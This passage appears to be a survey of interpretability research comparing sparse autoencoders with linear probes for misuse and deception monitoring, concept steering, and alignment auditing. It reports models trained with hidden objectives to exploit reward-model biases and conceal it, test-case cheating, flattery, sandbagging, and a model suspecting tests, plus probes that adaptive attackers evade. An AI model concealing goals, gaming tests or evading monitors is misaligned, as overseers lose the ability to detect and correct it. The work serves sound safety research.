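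Synthetic tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest how accurate classifiers could be if feature directions were recovered well. The classifiers had to tell whether one planted feature was above a threshold in new combinations of features. With the true directions, accuracy was about 0.97. When there were at most 500 features, an older dictionary-learning method recovered the directions well enough to reach 0.92, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe. SAEs had no consistent advantage over linear probes.

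So the DeepMind team's original idea can work when the learned features are good enough. But the label in this experiment depended on a single feature, which is the most favourable case for a sparse method. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, the older method beat a TopK SAE by 1.2 percentage points on average but beat a linear probe by only 0.2. Those tests used familiar kinds of text, so they don't show whether better features would help with unfamiliar jailbreaks.

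Better recovery would not help with accidental cues or with a concept that is spread over hundreds of features. A perfect SAE would have a perfect latent for question marks, and a sparse probe trained on uncleaned data might still choose it. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks raised a similar objection in a discussion of the results, saying he expected that even a complete and accurate set of latents might not let sparse probes generalise much better than ordinary ones. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is not a claim specific to SAEs. A fairer test would let a person choose which latents the classifier may use, based on their understanding of the latents.

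Smith and colleagues came close to running this test when they used latents to find accidental cues, but they removed the cues from the data, so the linear probe benefited too. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, replied to Marks that detecting harmful intent is an important task and that failing at it still counts against SAEs. He would have been happy with a result slightly below that of linear probes, but he took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. This was one of several results that led the team to lower the priority of SAE research.

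Another commenter pointed out that the model's own concept might differ slightly from the one in the labels, in which case an SAE that captured the model's concept accurately would lose to a probe trained on the labels. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ran roughly this kind of test in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They found that a probe on a few refusal-related latents was better than an ordinary probe at separating plainly harmful requests from disguised ones that the model had answered. Such a probe might help to explain why a jailbreak works, but a misuse monitor has to flag both kinds of request rather than tell them apart.

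### How far the result generalises

The linear probe scored 0.999, so this task could show that SAEs were worse or about as good, but not that they were noticeably better. A harder task would be a fairer test of SAEs, and detecting harmful requests is often much harder than it was here.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on one harmful dataset at a time, with Alpaca as the harmless data. Accuracy was about 99% on held-out prompts from the same datasets but fell sharply on new ones. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B, for example, went from 99.5% to 29.0% on HarmBench and 41.7% on AdvBench. The team then kept the phrasing of harmful requests but made their content harmless. The probes still classified most of these as harmful, with accuracy between 8% and 37%. When the team also changed the phrasing, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. So the probes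 had relied heavily on the phrasing of requests, much as a probe in the DeepMind experiment could have relied on question marks before the DeepMind team cleaned the data.

Smith and colleagues probably avoided the worst of this by cleaning their data and including disguises and look-alikes in training. Their metric, AUROC, is also easier to do well on than accuracy, because it depends only on the order of the scores and not on a fixed threshold. If a probe's scores on a new dataset all drop by the same amount, it may miss nearly all the harmful prompts and still have an AUROC of 0.999. Someone running a monitor has to set a threshold before seeing new kinds of attack, so a high AUROC alone doesn't show that the monitor will work.

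AUROC can also be much lower. David and Fomin trained probes on all but one of a series of datasets and tested them on the one left out. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC for HarmBench was 0.81. It rose to 0.91 when they added a short instruction after the prompt, asking the model to classify the prompt, and read the activations at that instruction. Smith and colleagues included HarmBench in their training data, and AdvBench, one of their OOD sources, is also largely a list of direct harmful instructions. Their OOD test may therefore have been closer to the training data than a completely new dataset would be.

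It is also unclear how much of the task requires a model's activations. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on 450 prompts designed so that alarming words appear in both the harmful and the harmless ones. On a separate test set, the probes' AUROC exceeded a text-only classifier's by as much as 0.20 but as little as 0.03. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that sounded harmful but weren't. Smith and colleagues compared only methods that read activations. Their look-alikes should make it harder to succeed by spotting words, but a text-only classifier would have shown how much harder.

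However, harder tests have not clearly favoured SAEs. With whole datasets held out, Fomin's linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.912, and a classifier on SAE latents had 0.838. The two used different layers, but raw activations from the SAE's layer worked about as well as those from the probe's layer, so the difference in layers probably doesn't explain the gap.

Tillman and Mossing's results were more favourable to SAEs. On OpenAI's data for harassment and violence, SAE probes that took each latent's highest value across the text outperformed ordinary probes that read only the last token. But on test data in other languages, or on conversations instead of single messages, SAE probes generalised worse in two of four comparisons. So the linear probe's near-perfect score depends a lot on the set-up, while SAE probes have been weak on unfamiliar data in several set-ups.

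Smith and colleagues expected linear probes to be useful for cheap monitoring, and Google has since deployed probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind them, which focused on requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, where averaging across the text can hide a small harmful part. Using the highest-scoring tokens or short stretches of text instead improved the results. The best probes were about as accurate as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but people who adapted their attacks to the probes could still often get past them. An SAE-based monitor would now have to compete with these probes, which are stronger than the simple linear probe that beat SAEs in 2025.

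## Probing on 113 datasets and steering by concept

Smith and colleagues tested SAEs on a single task, while Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 datasets and four conditions in which they expected SAEs to have an advantage. SAE probes did not help on average in any of the four conditions. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on 500 concepts, both for detecting a concept and for making a model write about it.

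### Adding SAE probes to a practitioner's toolkit

Each of the 113 datasets consists of texts labeled with the answer to a yes-or-no question. The questions range from easy ones, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used Gemma 2 9B and read its activation at the last token of each text. Their SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents, chosen the same way as in SAEBench.

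They compared these with five standard methods applied to the activations themselves: an ordinary linear probe, a linear probe on the activations' main directions of variation, a nearest-neighbour classifier, an ensemble of decision trees and a small neural network.

Someone building a classifier has to choose a method before seeing how it performs on new data. The team imitated this with a "quiver of arrows" test. For each dataset, they picked the standard method with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on test data. Then they added SAE probes to the options and repeated the procedure. The change in test AUROC measures how much SAE probes help a practitioner, and it can be negative. Suppose a linear probe has an AUROC of 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe has 0.91 and 0.88. Adding the SAE probe changes the choice and lowers the test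 AUROC by 0.01.

With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, validation selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The team had not expected SAEs to help much here. An SAE loses some of the information in an activation, and with enough data an ordinary probe can find the right direction by itself.

Like Smith and colleagues, they hoped that a probe limited to a few latents would be less easily misled, and they tested this under harder conditions:

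- **Scarce data:** as few as two training examples.
- **Class imbalance:** between 5% and 95% of the examples are positive.
- **Label noise:** up to half of the training labels are flipped.
- **Shifted data:** the test texts differ from the training texts, for example because they are in another language or are about cartoon characters instead of historical figures.

Validation picked SAE probes for as many as 40 datasets in some of these settings, but the average test score did not improve at any level of scarcity or imbalance. Validation data is misleading when its labels are wrong or it differs from the test data, so for the last two conditions the team compared one SAE probe directly with a linear probe. The SAE probe had no advantage with noisy labels and often did worse on shifted data.

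In one of the eight shifted datasets, the task was to tell whether a text contains the phrase "living room". A single latent did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. A latent can therefore seem to match a concept but cover only its English wording. Removing latents whose descriptions seemed irrelevant to the task raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two datasets, much less than the shift in data had lowered it.

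### Early gains that disappeared

In an earlier post, Kantamneni and Engels reported much better results for SAE probes, which beat the best standard method in 27% of cases across more than 60 datasets. SAE probes won in 35% of cases with fewer than 34 training examples, and on over 40% of datasets when 30% of the labels were wrong. Kantamneni and Engels later added a note at the top of the post saying that SAE probes were not a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

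A win rate like this can come largely from chance. Suppose an SAE probe is truly worse by 0.02 AUROC on every dataset, and each measured difference has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The SAE probe will still appear to win on about 25% of the datasets. Wins are useful only if you can predict where they will occur. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that validation scores could not reliably identify the noisy datasets on which the SAE probe would be better.

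A second apparent gain came from using more than the last token. In work they described as preliminary, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) had trained classifiers at Anthropic to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. When they took each latent's highest value across the prompt, SAE classifiers did about as well as classifiers on raw activations, or slightly better, on prompts written by a language model, but slightly worse on prompts written by people. The largest difference was on prompts translated into other languages or put into unusual encodings, where the SAE classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the classifier on raw activations.

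Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the comparison was unfair to raw activations, because the Anthropic team had also taken the highest value of each number in the activation separately. The highest value of a latent may show how strongly a concept appeared anywhere in the text, but a single number in an activation usually has no clear meaning. A better way to combine tokens is an attention probe, which learns two vectors. For activations $a_1, a_2, \dots$ it computes

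$$\text{score} = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(v \cdot a_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot a_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot a_s}}$$

The vector $v$ reads the property from each token, and $q$ determines how much each token counts.

On a sample of the datasets, SAE probes beat the standard methods 2.2% of the time when both used only the last token. When only the SAE probes could use the whole text, they won 19.6% of the time. This fell to 8.7% once the standard methods included an attention probe, which also reads the whole text, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from reading more of the text.

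The Anthropic team also trained a classifier on the residual, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. It did about as well as the classifiers on the latents or on the whole activation, so a classifier can succeed on information that the SAE missed. The team suggested that this happens because shrinkage leaves a small amount of every feature in the residual.

### Finding mislabelled sentences

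Kantamneni and colleagues also found a latent that seemed to detect ungrammatical text more accurately than the labels in CoLA, a widely used collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. The latent often fired on sentences that were labelled grammatical but looked wrong, such as "Our love their." The team asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences. Their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the original labels, compared with 13% in an earlier check by human judges.

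On those disputed sentences, the single latent agreed with the vote more often than a linear probe did. But the latent, the probe and the original labels were about equally accurate across all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse than the probe on the undisputed ones. For example, if a quarter of the sentences were disputed, a latent that was right on 50% of those and 83% of the rest would have an overall accuracy of about 75%, the same as a probe that was right on 30% and 90%. Some of the latent's advantage on the disputed sentences may come from following the original labels less closely, since a classifier that copied those labels perfectly would get every disputed sentence wrong, while a coin toss would get about half of them right.

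When the team looked at where the linear probe disagreed with the labels, they found that it also flagged many of the same sentences. In another dataset, of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a latent that fired on full stops led the team to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended with one. They found the same cue by running the linear probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text, where it responded most strongly to punctuation.

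In their later post, Subhash and Josh still considered this kind of work the best case for SAEs. The latents already had descriptions online, so finding the problems took much less effort. They also thought a linear probe, which mixes all its cues together, might hide a false cue that was only the second or third most important. Their experiments didn't measure how much time SAEs save, though that could matter to an auditor.

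### Newer designs and better reconstruction

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, all trained on Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs reconstruct activations better with the same number of active latents, but their probing scores were only slightly higher, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

A design from October 2026 had similar results. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) applied a learned linear transformation to the activation and used the same directions in the transformed space to detect features and to reconstruct them. Their SAE beat the other available SAEs of the same size on SAEBench's sparse-probing tasks. On the 113 datasets it was only marginally better, and at a larger size a Matryoshka SAE matched it at one layer and beat it at another.

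Another experiment deleted a third of the dimensions from Gemma-2-2B's activations, choosing the directions with the least average effect on the model's output. This discarded information that an SAE would normally have to reconstruct, yet probes limited to a few of the activation's values improved on SAEBench and did no worse on the 113 datasets. Explained variance weights each direction by how much it varies, whether or not a probe or the model needs it, so it is not surprising that better reconstruction hasn't reliably produced better probes.

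### Deception and personal data

In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published linear probes for detecting it. Goodfire, an interpretability company, cites this work in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* as evidence that SAE probes generalise less well than probes on raw activations.

Linear probes don't solve the problem either. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained linear probes on Apollo's role-playing examples and tested them on three other kinds of deception. AUROC was 0.874 when the model denied insider trading under questioning and 0.706 when it wrote a misleading report about the trading. For sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly on a test, AUROC was 0.606, little better than guessing.

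The activations contained the information needed to do better. Yoo and Skapars took the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most. When they used labelled examples from the new task to choose 8 to 15 of these directions, probes trained only on role-playing worked almost as well on the new task as probes trained on it directly. They then had a language model read examples from both ends of each direction and judge whether the contrast should carry over to other situations. Using only the 19 best-rated directions raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on misleading reports and from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

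This supports part of the original case for sparse probes, since choosing a few directions by their meaning helped a classifier generalise. But the directions came from principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that takes much less compute than training an SAE. The study used only one model and one source of training data, and did not compare these directions with SAE latents.

Goodfire's own results are the clearest exception to the negative pattern. Goodfire built detectors for names, addresses and other personal data in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. To protect customers' privacy, the team trained the detectors on artificial messages, then tested them on real ones. SAE probes found more of the personal data there than probes on raw activations, including attention probes. Rakuten put the SAE probes into use. However, a smaller language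 model the team had fine-tuned for the task found as many exact matches and more partial ones.

Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from earlier work, including that its probes classify single tokens instead of whole prompts. It also trained its SAE on both English and Japanese, and the SAE probes lost their advantage on English-only data. The "living room" latent failed on French, and the Gemma Scope SAEs had been trained mainly on English. An SAE's training data may therefore largely determine whether its probes transfer between languages, though no experiment here isolates the effect of training data.

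*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey from October 2026, argues that positive and negative results on classification need not contradict each other, because studies differ in which tokens they read, which latents they select and which baselines they use. That is reasonable, but some of these differences favour SAEs more than others. SAE probes have rarely beaten strong supervised baselines in studies with plenty of labels. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same gap on synthetic data.

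### Detecting 500 concepts in AxBench

AxBench seems to give SAEs an advantage, because its concepts come from descriptions of SAE latents, so each concept has a latent that is supposed to represent it. Wu and colleagues took 500 descriptions for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, a language model wrote texts that express it, and the team paired these with ordinary answers that don't. The supervised methods had 144 labelled examples per concept. The test also included texts that use a related word in a different sense, to catch detectors that respond only to the word.

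The simplest supervised method subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones:

$$w = \bar{a}_{\text{positive}} - \bar{a}_{\text{negative}}$$

To detect the concept, it takes the dot product of an activation with $w$. To steer the model, it adds a multiple of $w$ to the activations while the model writes. Wu and colleagues had a language model rate each steered text from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), followed the user's instruction ($i$) and read fluently ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

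$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

which is zero if any rating is zero. A text with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, while a fluent answer that ignores the concept gets nothing.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
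| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |

(All scores are averages over the four layers. ReFT-r1 is the team's own method, which learns one direction for both detection and steering. LoRA trains a small set of added weights.)

Most of the SAEs' failure at detection seems to come from bad descriptions. Using the labelled examples to pick the best latent for each concept raised AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. A good latent usually existed, but the concept's description was often attached to a different latent. This is a serious problem for an auditor who searches latents by description, and a synthetic benchmark like SynthSAEBench can't reveal it, because its latents have no descriptions.

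The supervised methods still did slightly better, and their labels cost little. Generating a text cost less than $0.00006, so 144 texts cost under a cent. Anyone who can name a concept can therefore get a decent detector for it at almost no cost. But a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914, so vocabulary was largely enough to identify the concept in these texts. The detection scores are therefore weak evidence about harder concepts such as deception, which a model can express in ordinary words.

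### Choosing latents for steering

The linear probe was one of the best methods for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering. This can happen when the numbers in an activation are correlated. Suppose a concept adds 1 to the first number and leaves the second unchanged, and both numbers also vary at random by the same amount, with a correlation of 0.9. The best linear detector subtracts 0.9 times the second number from the first, which cancels most of the shared variation, so its direction is $(1, -0.9)$. Adding that direction changes the second number almost as much as the first, even though the concept affects only the first. The difference in means is $(1, 0)$, which is the change the concept makes.

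Similarly, an SAE latent that detects a concept may not steer the model toward it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes latents that detect something in the input from latents that affect the output. One latent fired on the word "primary", but amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing the phrase "primary school". Amplifying a latent for hair in a later layer made the model write fluently about a girl's hair, as intended.

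To find latents of the second kind, Arad and colleagues amplified each latent on a neutral prompt and measured whether the words associated with its direction became more likely. On Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents that passed this test raised the AxBench steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The new scores were close to ReFT-r1's at layer 20 (0.630) and above it at layer 31 (0.401), but far below the score for prompting, about 1.07.

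Their headline claim of a two- to threefold improvement partly reflects a higher starting point. Their unfiltered SAEs already scored well above the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues reported, perhaps because the instructions differed or the judge was inconsistent. The filtered average also leaves out concepts whose latents failed the test, while the averages for the other methods cover all concepts.

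Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the descriptions instead. They matched latents to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. On several sites, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting was still better. The comparison with LoRA is loose, because LoRA was tested on all of AxBench's concepts, while the SAEs were tested only on the concepts they matched best.

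Removing Arad and colleagues' output test from this procedure made only a modest difference. Latents that reliably detected a topic were therefore often good at steering towards it too, which seems to conflict with the finding that detection is a poor predictor of steering. One possible reason is that Stack Exchange tags describe the topic of a whole post, whereas many of the latents in the other study responded to single words. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) takes a third approach. It finds that picking only the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best choice, and suggests also including latents whose directions are similar to a probe's, since an SAE may have split one concept among several latents.

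### What a probe reads and what the model uses

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an SAE to test whether a probe reads the same information the model uses. They gave Gemma-2-9B factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and examined a linear probe for truth.

One ranking of the latents used $|v \cdot d_i|$, the overlap between the probe's weights $v$ and each latent's direction $d_i$. A second ranking used how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to small changes in each latent. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

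The team then removed groups of latents from the activations. Removing latents that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of statements with 16 latents and 27% with 54. Removing latents that mattered only to the probe changed about 6%, and removing random latents changed about 1%. The gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when the team ranked the latents on half of the statements and tested on the other half.

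The shared latents had more effect, as expected, since the team had selected them partly for their influence on the answer. The low overlap is more informative, but it depends on the method used to measure what the probe reads. The first ranking ignores how strongly each latent fires, so a latent that doesn't fire on these statements can still rank high. When the team took firing into account, the latents they selected changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the same number chosen by direction alone.

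Removing the shared latents also did not make the model honest. In one test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True". The latents influenced which word the model gave, but removing them did not make its answers correct.

For monitoring, a signal that the model doesn't use can be good enough if it keeps appearing whenever the behaviour does. Relying on it is riskier under new conditions, where the signal and the behaviour may no longer occur together. Explaining or changing a behaviour requires latents that help cause it. SynthSAEBench can't test for this, because no model uses its artificial activations. A planted feature counts equally in the benchmark's scores whether the corresponding feature in a real model would drive the output or have no effect on it.

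## Auditing models for unknown behaviours

The detection and steering tests all started from a known concept, such as harmful intent or deception. An auditor often doesn't know which concept to look for, and so can't label examples or train a probe. The strongest argument for SAEs is that they can still be used in this situation, because they need no labels. Their losing to linear probes at detection does little to weaken that argument.

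### Concepts as inputs and as answers

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) that the good and bad results for SAEs come from different kinds of task. In AxBench and the 113 probing datasets, the experimenter supplies a concept, and the method has to detect it or steer the model towards it.

In the tasks where SAEs have done well, the goal is to identify an unknown concept. One such task is to find which concepts in a news headline predict how many people will engage with it. Another is to find what a language model represents while it adds two numbers or plans the next line of a poem. An "unknown" concept here may be familiar once someone points it out, and the difficulty is picking it from all the others.

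However, the headline task is easier than most audits because researchers have engagement figures for the headlines and can rank latents by how well they predict those figures. An auditor with no particular suspicion has nothing to rank latents by and has to judge which ones look worrying. Reading every latent in a large SAE is impractical. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 94,000 hours to read the 34 million latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE.

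Labels have also become very cheap. At the prices Wu and colleagues paid for AxBench, a language model could write training examples for 10,000 imaginable flaws for less than $100, and an auditor could train a probe for each one. Those probes might rely too much on wording, as other probes have. But they would test for so many flaws that an SAE's advantage would mainly be in finding those that neither a person nor a language model would think to list.

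### A model with a hidden objective

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known test of whether auditors can find such a flaw. They gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams who didn't know what it was to find it. They called this an auditing game.

The model in the game had learned the objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, whether or not users wanted it. Reward models score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give high-scoring answers. They can have biases, such as preferring longer answers, which a language model might learn to exploit.

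Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues later used the same model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They describe two stages of training. The model was first trained on a large collection of text that included made-up documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The model was then trained to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

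An auditor could therefore notice many odd habits without winning. To win, the auditor had to find the reason behind them.

Three of the four human teams succeeded. They could examine the model's internals and search its training data, whereas the fourth could only prompt the model. The winners used SAEs alongside other techniques, including searching the data and trying to get the model to reveal the hidden behaviour. Because the losing team lacked both the SAEs and the data, the result doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed. Nobody measured feature recovery in the game either.

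### Whether searching the data would have been enough

An auditing game with human teams is hard to repeat because players who know the answer can't play again. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, replaced the teams with AI agents that could play any number of times. Interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning, were key to winning.

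The SAE's usefulness depended on its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the 2025 agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the fictional study. They failed with an SAE trained without those documents, and that SAE had not learned a clear latent for reward-model bias.

This suggests that the first SAE may have been mainly a complicated way to search the training data. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of safety papers, makes the same criticism of the original game. An auditor who already has the data can search it directly, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this worked well. When their agents could search only the data from the first stage, they often searched for something like "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately. Agents that could search the data from both stages did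 worse, because they assumed that the problem came from the later stage and spent most of their time on that data.

So a simple search would have been enough for someone looking in the right place, partly because the game's designers had planted documents that explain the whole idea. A flaw that arises by accident may have no document that explains it, or may come from many examples that look harmless on their own.

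The comparison between the two SAEs is also the closest thing here to a test of whether feature recovery matters to an auditor. Only the SAE that had a latent for the relevant concept led to wins. The comparison covers just one concept, and nobody calculated a recovery score for either SAE. But if the pattern is general, an auditor needs to know whether an SAE covers rare concepts, which the F1 score in SynthSAEBench doesn't measure.

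### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a tool that could find the hidden objective without the documents that reveal it. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary sentences instead of a list of latents. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation $a$ and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only this description and produces an estimate $\hat{a}$ of the activation.

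Both models are trained to make the estimate accurate. For each activation, the verbaliser writes several descriptions, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write the ones that led to a small error $\|a - \hat{a}\|^2$. The reconstructor learns to turn descriptions into better estimates. Accuracy is measured by explained variance, as for an SAE, and the NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

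The two models could score well without writing readable descriptions, by inventing a private code. To prevent this, the team first trained both of them on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be paying attention to at a given point in a text. This training alone brought the explained variance to between 0.3 and 0.4. The team then looked for signs of a private code by paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French. The explained variance fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the descriptions.

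The descriptions often contain false details. An NLA describing a passage about Korean historical records named a royal chronicle that the passage never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and so are claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens.

To test NLAs, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit the model with the hidden objective. They chose this auditor because it was unfamiliar with the original game. They trained both an NLA and an SAE on general text that excluded the documents about the fictional study. An audit succeeded if its report established that the model knew its habits exploited documented biases of reward models.

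Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that without access to the training data, the auditor won 12% to 15% of the time with the NLA. Without the NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA to the response and found descriptions mentioning known biases of reward models. The SAE did not reliably help, with or without the training data. It had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none that revealed the idea connecting them.

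A success rate of 12% to 15% is more useful if an auditor can run many audits. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 72% to 80%, compared with at most 26% at a rate of 3%. The auditor would still have to work out which of the ten reports were correct.

The comparison with the SAE isn't quite even, because the NLA began as a copy of a model trained on text about the fictional study. Its output may therefore reflect that training as well as the activation. This helps an auditor who only wants leads, since a developer can always copy its own model, but it makes the NLA weaker evidence about what a particular activation contains. The team also read activations from a layer where earlier research on this model had found a feature for reward-model bias. When an NLA was trained on a later layer, its output included specific habits but never the underlying idea.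 An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

**Use on real models.** NLAs have also helped with problems that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when researchers changed it to "champagne". The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language.

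In another investigation, SAE-type features served as a check on the NLA. A tool had returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. A trace of the model's computation showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active in the original problem. An SAE may therefore help confirm a suspicion that came from another method.

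The team also used NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions indicated that it suspected a test in 16% of transcripts, though Claude never wrote this down. In ordinary use, the figure was under 1%. These percentages depend on how many tokens the team sampled from each transcript, so they are better for comparing situations than for measuring how often the model suspects a test.

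NLAs need much more compute than SAEs. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens of output. An SAE needs only one small calculation per token. This difference matters less for auditing a few suspicious transcripts than for continuous monitoring, which Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a priority (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

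Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared auditors using different tools, rather than better and worse versions of the same tool, and they had no measure of feature recovery. The nearest substitute is explained variance. As it rose during training, the NLAs also did better on tests where the right answer was known, such as inferring facts about a user. The relationship was less clear between models. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest explained variance of the three tested but the best results on four of five tests, though the models differ in too many ways for a fair comparison.

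*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a more worrying result from changing the guesses that an NLA first learns from, using the open model Qwen2.5-7B. When these guesses were entirely implausible, the NLA still reached almost the same explained variance, but 99.3% of the statements it produced were implausible. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the descriptions are true, just as it didn't show that the latents of Matching Pursuit SAEs were reliable.

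### AuditBench

One model with one hidden objective can't show which tools work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for auditors to investigate, all trained from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The models cover 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that handles only the test cases.

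The team planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown it. At first, many of the models confessed when asked, so the team trained them not to. The milder version of this training used only answers with the confession removed, while the stronger version also used the original confessions as examples to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession produced 56 models.

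The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and, in most runs, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right. The team ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool, or 896 per tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with helper | 53.2% |
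| Choosing how the answer begins, with helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. The first, text completion, removes the chat format and has the model continue a piece of text. The second has the model write what a user might say next, and the third forces its answer to start with certain words. With each tool, another language model writes many varied prompts, so the auditor doesn't have to think of them. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. When asked to write users' messages, it invented users who worked there, and the auditor could then test how it treated them. None of the tools that read the model's internals helped with this behaviour.

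SAEs provided little benefit on any of the four kinds of model. The SAE tool ran 50 general prompts through the model and collected the 50 strongest latents at each token. Another language model then discarded tokens whose latents had no common theme. Goodfire had made the SAEs for the original Llama model, so they may have had no latents for what a model learned only when the team planted a behaviour in it. General prompts may also fail to trigger a behaviour that appears only in particular situations.

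The five tools that use internals, including SAEs, raised the auditor's average success rate only on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On these models, the rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training, it stayed at about 34%. With the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 percentage points for models that had learned from documents and by 3.8 for those that had learned from conversations.

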